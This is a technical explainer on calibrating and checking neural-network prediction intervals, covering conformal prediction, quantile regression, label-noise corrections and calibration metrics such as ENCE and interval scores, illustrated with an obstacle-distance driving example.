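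## What a calibrated prediction interval promises and how one is made

Developers can correct a prediction interval without knowing where its uncertainty comes from. They compare the network's predictions with measured targets in held-out cases and adjust the intervals until they contain enough of the targets to match the stated probability. How much a driver can learn about one scene from an adjusted interval depends on what that probability averages over.

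### Average coverage and coverage at one input

Let C(x) be the interval at input x, and let α be the share of misses its maker allows, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define two different promises. Marginal coverage means

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the new case, features and target alike, comes at random from the same population as the data. Conditional coverage means

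P(y is in C(x), given x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Both probabilities also average over the data used to build the interval. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

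The same thing can happen with obstacles. Suppose 90% of scenes are clear, with a noise standard deviation of 2 m, and 10% are foggy, with one of 6.25 m. An interval of ±5.15 m in every scene contains 99% of measured distances in clear scenes and 59% in fog. Its marginal coverage is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%,

so it is calibrated, but it misses two measurements in five when visibility is worst.

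Even conditional coverage does not make an interval useful. A method that returns the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty interval the other 5%, at random, has exactly 95% coverage at every input but gives the driver no information. An interval also needs to be sharp, meaning narrow. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, measure sharpness by the average width, while Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use the average variance of the predictive distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecast can be calibrated while ignoring the features. In the distance example, that forecast would be 30 ± 7.1 m for every obstacle.

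Prediction intervals can be sharp and have conditional coverage at the same time. Intervals of ±3.9 m in clear scenes and ±12.3 m in fog have 95% coverage in both, and their average half-width is 4.8 m, less than the 5.15 m of the constant-width interval.

### Why a network's own intervals miss their level

Dewolf and colleagues give two main reasons why intervals from mean-and-variance networks and ensembles have poor coverage. The methods may rest on false assumptions, such as that errors follow a bell curve, or they may be correct only with unlimited data.

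The second cause matters even when the first is absent. The usual interval, the estimated mean plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, treats both estimates as exact. Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, found that it contained too few new targets in simulations with normally distributed noise and large samples. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, report that overfitting also typically leaves uncorrected network intervals with too little coverage.

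The gap between nominal and actual coverage is hard to predict, so it has to be measured on held-out data. In *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors*, Keren, Cummins and Schuller (2018) trained networks that divide the range of the target into 10, 30 or 60 bins and give each bin a probability. They tested the networks on four tasks, including estimating a person's age from a photograph. In one task, coverage was 22 percentage points away from a nominal level of 66%. In the age task, coverage at the same nominal level was less than half a point away with 10 bins and more than 13 points away with 60.

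### Rescaling the variance

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation σ by the same factor. For each held-out case, developers calculate (y − μ)²/σ², where y is the observed value and μ is the predicted mean, and then average the results. An average of 4 means that the errors are typically twice as large as predicted, so developers double every σ. Jordahn and colleagues used a correction of this kind on variances that were far too small.

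Rescaling gets the variance right on average, but the usual multipliers, such as 1.96 for 95%, are still based on normally distributed errors. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a nominal 95% interval with the correct variance contains 93.7% of targets. A nominal 99% interval contains 97.4%, so it misses more than twice as often as it should. Developers can avoid this by choosing the multiplier from the held-out errors, as the conformal methods described below do.

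Rescaling every σ by a single factor also leaves the relative widths of the intervals unchanged. If the network predicts the same σ in fog and in clear weather, the intervals will still be equally wide in both after rescaling.

### Recalibrating the quantiles

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the whole predictive distribution, not only its variance. They call a forecast calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the targets falls below the predicted p-quantile, which is the value below which the forecast places probability p. A 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile.

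For each held-out case, their method computes the probability the network gave to values below the measured target. It then calculates the fraction of cases in which this probability was at most p, for each p, and fits a curve R(p) that never decreases. If only 80 of 100 targets fell below their predicted 95% quantiles, R(0.95) is 0.80, and the method relabels that quantile as the 80% one. The real 95% quantile is at the level where R reaches 0.95, which might be the network's 99.5% quantile. Keren and colleagues adjust intervals similarly, searching for the nominal level that gives the coverage they want. In most of their experiments, the remaining coverage error was 0 to 2 percentage points.

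Kuleshov and colleagues tested their method on the Make3D depth images that Kendall and Gal had used. The sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies at a set of levels fell from 0.055 to 0.024. On eight smaller datasets, this sum fell every time with Bayesian neural networks but rose slightly on two with Bayesian linear regression. They fitted R on the training data and saw little overfitting, although they advise using separate data.

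This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. Because R is the same function for every input, coverage can be correct overall even when the intervals are too narrow in fog and too wide elsewhere.

### Quantile regression

A network can also learn the ends of the interval directly. To predict the p-quantile of the target, developers train an output q with the loss

p × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) if it is below.

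Its usual name is the pinball loss. For p = 0.95, each metre by which q falls short of the target costs 0.95, and each metre by which q exceeds it costs 0.05, so training pushes q upwards until few targets lie above it. To see where this stops, raise q by a tiny amount. The loss falls at rate p for targets above q and rises at rate 1 − p for targets below. The two effects balance when

p × P(y > q) = (1 − p) × P(y < q),

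which happens when a share p of the targets lies below q. The car in the earlier decision example, for which overestimates cost nine times as much as underestimates, was in effect minimising this loss with p = 0.1.

A 90% interval needs two outputs, for p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. Its width can vary with the input, it can extend further on one side than the other, and the loss does not assume a bell curve. The outputs can cross, so that the lower end exceeds the upper one. Kivaranovic and colleagues prevent this by having the network output a lower end, a median and an upper end, where the median is the lower end plus a nonnegative amount and the upper end is the median plus another nonnegative amount.

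Learned quantiles can still be wrong. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) found that 90% intervals from quantile networks had an average coverage of 88.5% across eleven datasets. They also cite results by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

### Split conformal prediction

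Conformal prediction turns any network's predictions into intervals with guaranteed marginal coverage. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so named because it splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. In the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present first, a 90% interval with 99 calibration cases takes these steps:

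1. Train the network on the training set, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the 99 calibration cases and record each absolute error, the distance between the measured target and the prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 and take the 90th smallest error, q.
5. For each new input, report the prediction ± q.

With n calibration cases and a nominal level of 1 − α, the method takes the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction to get the interval. For example, if k is 90 and the 90th smallest error is 3.5 m, a prediction of 32 m becomes an interval from 28.5 to 35.5 m.

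The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Adding the new case's error to the 99 calibration errors gives 100 errors. None of these cases was used to train the network, so the errors are exchangeable too, and the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, assuming no ties. The new target lies inside its interval exactly when its error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which is the same as being among the 90 smallest of all 100 errors. The probability of this is 90/100.

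In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties among the errors can only raise the coverage. Romano and colleagues found that one version of their intervals had more coverage than intended on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where many errors were equal.

The "+ 1" stands for the new case, and it matters in small samples. With ten calibration cases, an interval set by the ninth smallest error covers nine of the ten, but it covers new targets only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. The formula gives the largest of the ten errors instead, which raises coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

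The proof does not require the network to be accurate. A network that always returned 30 m would get intervals of about ±5.9 m, and these would also have 90% coverage. The training set cannot also serve as the calibration set, because the network was fitted to it and a new case's error would tend to rank too high among the training errors. The proof also fails if conditions change between calibration and use.

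Holding back data for calibration leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this split but requires retraining the model for every candidate value of the new target, which is impractical for a large network.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The guaranteed 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a developer has only one calibration set. If the model's errors on that set happen to be small, q will be too small for every later prediction.

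*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes how much this matters when the cases are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) treats the long-run coverage that a given calibration set produces as a random quantity with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for shares between 0 and 1. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is

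α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% level, the variance of coverage across calibration sets is 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. Around 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

A cautious developer can use a larger error than the formula requires. Using the 95th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. Average coverage rises to 95%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals become about a fifth wider. Kivaranovic and colleagues prove a similar high-probability guarantee for a method that trains networks at several nominal levels and picks one using held-out data.

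High nominal levels need many calibration cases. For a 99.9% interval, k is 0.999 × (n + 1), rounded up, which exceeds n when there are fewer than 999 cases. There is then no kth smallest error, so the method has to return an infinite interval. With 999 cases, the half-width is the largest error in the set, so one badly measured distance can set the width of every interval. The intervals can also be too narrow. About 5% of calibration sets of this size give a miss rate above 0.3%, three times the nominal rate.

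### Conformal intervals of varying width

The basic method gives every input an interval of the same width, so it has the problem with fog described earlier. The proof also holds for any other score that measures how badly a target fits the network's prediction, provided that developers fix the score's formula before looking at the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the choice of score still largely determines whether the intervals are useful.

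One possible score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, |y − μ|/σ. If the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 1.8, the interval is μ ± 1.8σ. This is the rescaling correction again, but the multiplier comes from the data instead of the bell curve. If the network predicts a σ of 2 m in clear scenes and 6 m in fog, the intervals are ±3.6 m and ±10.8 m.

The common version of this method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors on the training set. Romano and colleagues argue that a large network's training errors may be close to zero, so they are a poor guide to where its errors on new data will be large. The conformal step restores average coverage by multiplying the predicted errors by a large factor, but the intervals are then too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. If the noise is constant, estimating it at every input also makes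 the intervals wider than necessary.

Developers can instead correct learned quantiles. Suppose the network predicts a range from 28 to 36 m. The score is the distance by which the measured target falls outside the range, or minus the distance to the nearer end if it falls inside. A measurement of 37 m scores 1, and a measurement of 31 m scores −3. Developers sort the 99 calibration scores and move both ends of every new range outwards by the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.6, the range becomes 27.4 to 36.6 m. If it is negative, the range shrinks.

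The table gives Romano and colleagues' results for neural networks at a nominal level of 90%, averaged over eleven datasets and 20 random splits of each. The widths are in multiples of the average absolute target.

| Intervals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Learned quantiles, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
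| Learned quantiles, conformal correction | 90.1% | 1.40 |

The corrected intervals are narrower than the uncorrected ones, which is surprising because the uncorrected networks had twice as much training data. They are narrower partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned which quantiles the corrected networks should learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conformal step.

The correction can also treat each end of the interval separately, so that at most 5% of targets fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. A driver may want this because an obstacle nearer than the lower end is more dangerous than one beyond the upper end. Treating the ends separately raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

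At about the same time, Kivaranovic and colleagues developed a related method that multiplies the distance from the predicted median to each end of the interval by a common factor, instead of adding a fixed amount. Sesia and Candès found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gives narrower intervals (*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, 2019).

Dewolf and colleagues applied conformal corrections to a wider range of models, including dropout networks and ensembles, on ten datasets. Coverage varied widely across datasets before correction, but was close to 90% for every kind of model afterwards. The choice of model therefore matters much less for average coverage after a conformal correction, though it still affects interval width.

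### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Conditional coverage would be a better guarantee, because the stated probability would hold in specific conditions, such as fog, as well as on average. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

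The reason is that data can never rule out strange behavior in a sufficiently small region. A window around a signal of 1 can be so narrow that the data almost certainly contain no case inside it. A second world could be identical except within that window, where the measured distances are spread evenly over a range of length L. Data from the two worlds look the same, so the method returns the same intervals in both. To contain 95% of the distances in the second world, its intervals inside the window must cover 95% of that range on average, so their expected length is at least 0.95L. Their expected length in the first world must be nearly as large. Since L can be any length, no finite expected length is enough.

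A method that returns the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise satisfies the theorem, because it has conditional coverage and infinite expected length.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a feature with only the values "clear" and "foggy". It also depends on requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution, including ones that jump at a single signal value, which few physical relations do. If developers assume that the distribution of distances changes smoothly with the signal, they can learn from nearby cases. Some methods then approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but this is assured only if the assumption holds. Wu and Politis use this approach with networks that estimate, for each of many possible distances, the probability that the target lies below it.

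One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. An ordinary marginal guarantee at 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in a single group with 10% of the cases, its miss rate would be 0.5%/0.1 = 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, though, the intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better for all distributions.

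### Partial substitutes

Workable compromises guarantee coverage only for certain groups. For example, developers can divide the inputs into a few groups beforehand and run split conformal prediction separately in each. In the fog example, this would give 95% coverage in clear scenes and 95% in foggy ones. Each group needs enough calibration cases. If 99 cases include only ten foggy ones, the 95% interval for fog is infinite, since a finite one needs at least 19. The guarantee for foggy scenes also doesn't extend to subgroups such as foggy scenes at night.

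Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, review several less rigid approaches. Gibbs and colleagues' method handles overlapping groups, such as fog and night. Hore and Barber's method draws a random point near the new input and guarantees coverage given that point. This guarantee is close to coverage among similar inputs, but Lee and Ren find it hard to interpret as a statement about the new input itself.

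Their own proposal treats the miss rate as a function that varies over the inputs and limits its overall size. An ordinary marginal guarantee limits the average miss rate. Lee and Ren mainly limit the root mean square, which penalises uneven miss rates because squaring gives large values more weight. The constant-width interval misses 1% of the time in clear scenes and 41% in fog. Its average miss rate is 5%, but the root mean square is

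√(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²) = 13%.

A method that keeps this figure at 5% would have to widen the interval in fog. Lee and Ren avoid the impossibility theorem by limiting miss rates averaged over neighboring inputs or with some other chosen set of weights. The guarantee then holds exactly, for any distribution and any sample size. In their simulations, when ordinary conformal intervals already had even coverage, the new intervals were hardly wider.

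Intervals can still miss often for a small group under this limit. If a kind of scene makes up 1% of cases, and the intervals miss half the time on those scenes but never elsewhere, the root mean square of the miss rate is only 5%. For rare and dangerous scenes, a separate calibration set gives clearer assurance, if developers can collect one.

### Noisy calibration labels

All these methods aim to cover the recorded targets, so noise in the recording instrument makes their intervals wider than the true distance requires.

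Suppose a network's errors relative to the true distance have a standard deviation of 1 m, and the instrument that recorded the calibration distances adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 m. The errors relative to the recorded distances then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 m. If the errors are normally distributed and there are many calibration cases, conformal prediction sets the 95% half-width near 4.4 m, although about 2 m would be enough for 95% coverage of the true distance. The wider interval is safe in the sense that it almost always contains the true distance, but it could make a car brake for obstacles far from its path.

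Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, propose a correction. ("Labels" are the recorded targets.) It needs to know the distribution of the label noise, and it assumes that, once the true value is given, this noise does not depend on the input. The method starts from the multiplier that ordinary conformal prediction would use and lowers it in small steps. At each step it does the following:

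1. For each possible recorded value, estimate how often the intervals of cases with that recorded value contain each possible target.
2. Treat these frequencies as a blurred version of those for the true values, with the noise as the blur, and reverse the blurring numerically.
3. Read off how often the intervals contain the true value.

It stops just before the estimated coverage of the true value drops below the nominal level.

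Cohen and colleagues tested this on networks that estimate a person's age from a hand or chest X-ray. They trained the networks on correct ages and added noise to the ages in the calibration set, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. The intervals had a nominal level of 90%, and their widths are given in standard deviations of age.

| Images | Calibration | Coverage of true age | Average width |
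|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Correct ages | 90.0% | 0.58 |
| Chest | Noisy ages | 96.1% | 0.95 |
| Chest | Noisy ages, corrected | 90.6% | 0.67 |
| Hand | Correct ages | 90.1% | 0.66 |
| Hand | Noisy ages | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Hand | Noisy ages, corrected | 90.1% | 0.74 |

The correction removed most of the excess width. It relies on approximations, so it lacks the exact guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. When Cohen and colleagues gave the method a noise estimate that was a quarter too high, coverage fell only to 88.5% on the chest images and 89.7% on the hand images.

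A small error in the noise estimate would matter more in the distance example, because the label noise there is twice as large as the network's own errors. If developers believed the noise was 2.1 m instead of 2 m, they would attribute 4.41 m² of the total variance of 5 m² to the instrument. That would leave a standard deviation of 0.77 m for the network's errors. The resulting interval, with a half-width of 1.5 m, would contain the true distance only 87% of the time.

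Cohen and colleagues also show how to estimate the label noise when nobody has measured it. If the network learned from equally noisy labels, its predicted variance includes the label noise, so the smallest predicted variances should reflect that noise alone. On the chest images, this method gave an estimate of 0.205 for a true value of 0.2. The method assumes that some inputs leave almost no doubt about the true target. If even the clearest scenes leave doubt about where the obstacle is, the noise estimate will include that doubt and the corrected intervals will be too narrow.

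Random noise in the recorded distances tends to make the intervals too wide, but a systematic error shifts them without widening them. If the instrument always reads 3 m too far and the network has learned from its readings, the network's predictions will also be 3 m too far. Its errors against the recorded distances could still have a standard deviation of 1 m, and conformal prediction would set a 95% half-width of about 2 m. These intervals would contain the true distance only about 15% of the time, and nothing in the calibration set would reveal the problem.

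## How calibration is checked

The basic check of prediction intervals is to count how many held-out targets fall inside them. This count is subject to sampling error, and it can match the intended coverage even when the intervals are wrong for many inputs, so researchers have added other checks. All of these checks assume that the held-out data come from the same conditions as the data the network will be used on.

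### Counting hits

If the intervals have 95% coverage and the n test cases are independent, the number of hits (true values that fall inside their intervals) has mean 0.95n and standard deviation √(n × 0.95 × 0.05). For 1,000 cases the standard deviation is 6.9, so anything from roughly 936 to 964 hits is compatible with calibration. A result of 930 is below this range and is evidence of too little coverage.

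A hit count consistent with 95% coverage does not prove calibration, because intervals with 94% coverage typically give about 940 hits in 1,000 cases, which is also consistent with 95%. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) calculates how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given shortfall. It takes about 200 cases to tell 90% coverage from 95%, and more than 2,000 to detect a gap of one percentage point.

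Checking for rare failures takes far more cases. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 cases is (1 − r)^3000, which is 5% when r is 0.1%. A perfect record over 3,000 cases therefore only shows that the miss rate is probably below about 0.1%. Showing in the same way that it is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a miss.

The textbook error bar for an observed coverage p over n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no misses, this gives zero, as if the coverage were known exactly. Pernot notes that experts agree this formula should be avoided, and instead uses a version of the Wilson interval, which contains the true coverages for which the observed count would be unsurprising. For 20 hits in 20 cases, it runs from about 80% to 100%.

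These calculations fail when the cases are not independent. Suppose 1,000 video frames show only 50 obstacles, and the prediction intervals for all 20 frames of an obstacle tend to contain or miss the true values together. The frames then provide about as much information as 50 independent cases, and the error bar grows from ±1.4 to ±6 percentage points.

The test cases must also be separate from the calibration set. With 999 calibration cases and a nominal level of 95%, split conformal prediction uses the 950th smallest error, so 950 of those 999 cases fall inside their intervals by construction. On 1,000 fresh cases, the count falls outside 936 to 964 about 14% of the time, compared with 4% for intervals whose coverage is exactly 95%. The extra variation comes from the calibration set, so a count outside this range is evidence about those particular intervals, not against conformal prediction.

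### Coverage at every nominal level

A network that outputs a full predictive distribution gives intervals at every nominal level, so developers can plot coverage against nominal level. Calibrated intervals give a diagonal line. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m, but the network predicts 1.5 m. Its 50% intervals contain 39% of targets, its 80% intervals 66% and its 95% intervals 86%, so the plotted line lies below the diagonal.

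The plot can also show that the assumed shape of the error distribution is wrong. In the earlier case of Laplace errors with the right standard deviation, the 99% intervals contain too few targets, but the 50% intervals contain 61%. The curve starts above the diagonal and then crosses below it, a pattern that a test at a single level could miss.

The plot cannot show whether the network predicts wider distributions for more uncertain cases. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) prove this with an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. The targets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each case, the network independently draws a random number z from the same distribution and predicts a Cauchy distribution centered on 0 with width |z|. The target divided by |z| follows a Cauchy distribution with width 1, so exactly a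 share p of the targets falls below the predicted p-quantile for every p. The plot is therefore a perfect diagonal, even though the widths are random.

Levi and colleagues made this criticism of the definition of calibration from Kuleshov and colleagues, who also measured sharpness. Pernot reconciles the two positions by pointing out that the plot tests calibration averaged over all cases, whereas Levi and colleagues wanted calibration to hold at each level of predicted uncertainty.

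### Z-scores, binned errors and interval scores

A z-score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, z = (y − μ)/σ. If σ is right for every case and the predictions have no systematic error, z² averages 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With 1,000 cases and bell-curve errors, averages between about 0.91 and 1.09 are compatible with calibration. Some researchers test the variance of z instead, which is unaffected by any constant error. If predicted distances are 2 m too long on average, and σ correctly gives the standard deviation of the errors around that average as 2 m, the variance of z is 1 but z² averages 2.

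Levi and colleagues' own check compares predicted and observed errors among cases with similar σ. Developers sort the test cases by σ and divide them into bins of equal size. For each bin they calculate the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ², and the root mean squared error (RMSE). A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and its usual summary is the expected normalised calibration error:

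ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

A bin with a predicted error of 2 m and an observed error of 2.5 m contributes 0.25. *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Busk, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) applies this with 15 bins, a common choice, to an ensemble that predicts the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. It tests the sum of the ensemble's data and model uncertainty.

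Binning is necessary because a single error is weak evidence about its σ. A prediction with a large σ can easily have a small error by chance. In Pernot's simulated data, where every σ was exactly right, the rank correlation between σ and the size of the error was only 0.49.

The interval score combines coverage and narrowness. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the target falls outside).

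A lower score is better. For a 95% interval from 28 to 36 m, a target of 31 m gives a score of 8, and a target of 37 m gives 8 + 40 × 1 = 48. The average score is lowest when the ends of the interval are the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

The table shows the results of these checks for the earlier example, in which half the obstacles are near, with a noise standard deviation of 1 m, and half are far, with a standard deviation of 3 m. Five networks predict the same correct mean but different standard deviations. The figures are for bell-curve noise and an unlimited number of test cases.

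| Predicted σ, near and far | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage, near and far | Average z² | ENCE | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 95% | 95%, 95% | 1.0 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 1.25 and 2.57 | 95% | 99%, 91% | 1.0 | 0.18 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 and 2.25 | 86% | 86%, 86% | 1.8 | 0.33 | 10.9 |
| 2.24 and 2.24 | 93% | 100%, 86% | 1.0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 3 and 1 (swapped) | 74% | 100%, 49% | 4.6 | 1.33 | 26.4 |

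The network that predicts 1.25 and 2.57 m passes the overall coverage and z-score checks because its errors in the two groups cancel, but the binned error reveals them. The network that predicts 2.24 m everywhere has a perfect binned error, because sorting by a constant σ cannot separate near obstacles from far ones. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much σ varies, as its standard deviation divided by its mean. This measure identifies the constant network, but it cannot distinguish the correct network from the swapped one, since both predict the same set of values.

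Another common statistic compares the average predicted variance with the average squared error over the whole test set. Both are 5 m² for the swapped network, the worst in the table, so the comparison does not reveal a problem. Z-scores are a better check because they divide each error by its own σ.

The interval score is lowest for the correct network, but it doesn't measure only calibration. The overconfident network in the third row scores better than the constant one despite having less coverage. A more accurate network can also score better than a better calibrated one. For example, a network whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 m scores 5.3 with intervals of ±1.5 m, which contain only 87% of targets. A network whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 m scores 9.4 with perfectly calibrated intervals.

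A practical weakness of ENCE is that no fixed value counts as a pass. Chance differences between RMV and RMSE keep it above zero even when the network is perfectly calibrated, and these differences get larger when more bins leave fewer cases in each. With 1,000 cases and normally distributed errors, a perfectly calibrated network gets an ENCE of about 0.07 with 15 bins and about 0.14 with 60. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, describes how ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, and proposes calculating it for many bin numbers and extrapolating to zero bins.

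The same paper shows that ENCE can depend on the order of the data in the file. One recalibration method had left 13,885 molecules with only 138 distinct values of σ, so the order of molecules with the same σ was arbitrary. In the worst order, with errors sorted by size, ENCE with 15 bins rose from 0.05 to 0.13. Random reordering hardly changed ENCE, but it reversed the result of the extrapolated test in about 8% of trials.

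### Coverage within groups

Counting hits separately for near and far obstacles would have revealed every faulty network in the table. Developers can group cases by a feature, by the predicted value or by the width of the interval. Grouping by width doesn't work if all the intervals are equally wide. In the earlier fog example, every interval was ±5.15 m, so grouping by width would not have separated the clear scenes, with 99% coverage, from the foggy ones, with 59%.

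Small groups give weak tests. Among 100 foggy scenes, calibrated intervals would have about 91 to 99 hits, so 59 hits would indicate miscalibration. Among ten foggy scenes, intervals with 59% coverage would still get eight or more hits about 15% of the time. Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Widening each group's error bar from 95% to 99.75% lowers that chance to about 5%.

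Checking coverage by group also requires someone to choose the right groups. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the list of groups with a classifier, a model trained to predict from the features whether an interval will contain the true value. If coverage is 95% at every input, no classifier can do better on new cases than always predicting 95%. In the fog example, that constant prediction has an average squared error of 0.0475, while a classifier that had learned to predict 99% in clear scenes and 59% in fog would have an error of 0.033. Older measures search for badly covered slices or bins of the inputs, which amounts to using a weak classifier. A good classifier finds more, but failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none.

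*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also estimates coverage at each input, but reports shortfalls and excesses separately. In the fog example, it would report an average shortfall of 36 points for 10% of cases and an average excess of 4 points for the other 90%. These cancel out in the overall coverage, even though a shortfall is a safety problem and an excess only makes intervals wider than necessary.

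Recent practice is moving towards checking calibration on subsets of cases as well as over the whole test set. Harris, Bench and colleagues' *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) is for makers and users of devices that estimate quantities such as blood pressure from light shone through the skin. They argue that a check over the whole test set isn't enough, because a clinician who acts on one reading needs that reading's uncertainty to be reliable. They suggest grouping cases by signal quality and reporting average interval width alongside coverage. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which studies the same kind of signal, acknowledges that binned results are still not perfectly local. *CREDO* (2026) proposes a new way to build intervals and reports overall coverage, coverage on outlying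 inputs and an interval score.

### When the checks disagree

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 measures on ensembles trained on 16 real and 10 artificial datasets. The measures fell into groups that often ranked the ensembles differently. Recalibrating the ensembles trained on real data with four standard methods improved at least one measure and worsened another in nearly every case. A developer could therefore make most recalibrations look successful by choosing which measures to report.

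To see which measures were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated calibrated predictions and then made them miscalibrated. When they cut every σ by 10%, coverage-based measures nearly always detected it, but interval scores and similar measures generally changed by less than the 3% that counted as detection. For example, if errors are normally distributed, narrowing 95% intervals by 10% lowers their coverage to 92% but raises the interval score by only 2%, because the narrower width offsets most of the penalty for extra misses.

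They conclude that the most dependable measures are ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion. The latter is the average width as a share of the target's range, multiplied by

1 + exp(50 × shortfall in coverage)

whenever coverage is below the nominal level. Its formula makes it a doubtful choice for judging one set of intervals. With 950 hits in 1,000 cases the multiplier is 1, and with 949 it is 2.05, though one hit is well within chance. Intervals of zero width get a score of 0, the best possible, while missing essentially every target.

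The benchmark also makes a questionable assumption about which changes make predictions worse. In one test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9. Several scores improved, which they counted as a flaw in those scores. But they had simulated the predictions by adding noise to the true values. Shrinking such predictions can make them more accurate because it also shrinks the noise, so the improved scores may have been correct.

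Wibbeke and colleagues support ENCE, but Pernot finds it unreliable when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Wibbeke and colleagues simulated errors from a bell curve whose width varied from case to case, so they did not test this problem thoroughly. They also measured changes from a known starting point, which a developer with one network and one test set does not have.

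### Heavy-tailed errors

One extreme case can dominate an average of squares. In a test set of 1,000, a single case with a z-score of 30 adds 0.9 to the average z², nearly doubling it, but changes the coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) examined nine published datasets of predicted chemical and material properties. The average z² and the comparison of average variance with average squared error gave opposite results for five of them. The usual error bars are also unreliable. On simulated data with 5,000 calibrated cases, a test that should accept calibration 95% of the time did so only about 65% of the time when the errors had the heaviest tails. Sorting cases into bins by σ does not solve this, because each bin can still contain extreme errors.

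Pernot then examined 33 datasets of material properties. In one, five extreme errors pushed the average z² to about 820, but the dataset technically passed the z² test because the error bar on that average was also very large. By Pernot's criterion, only 17 of the datasets had tails light enough for the test to be reliable.

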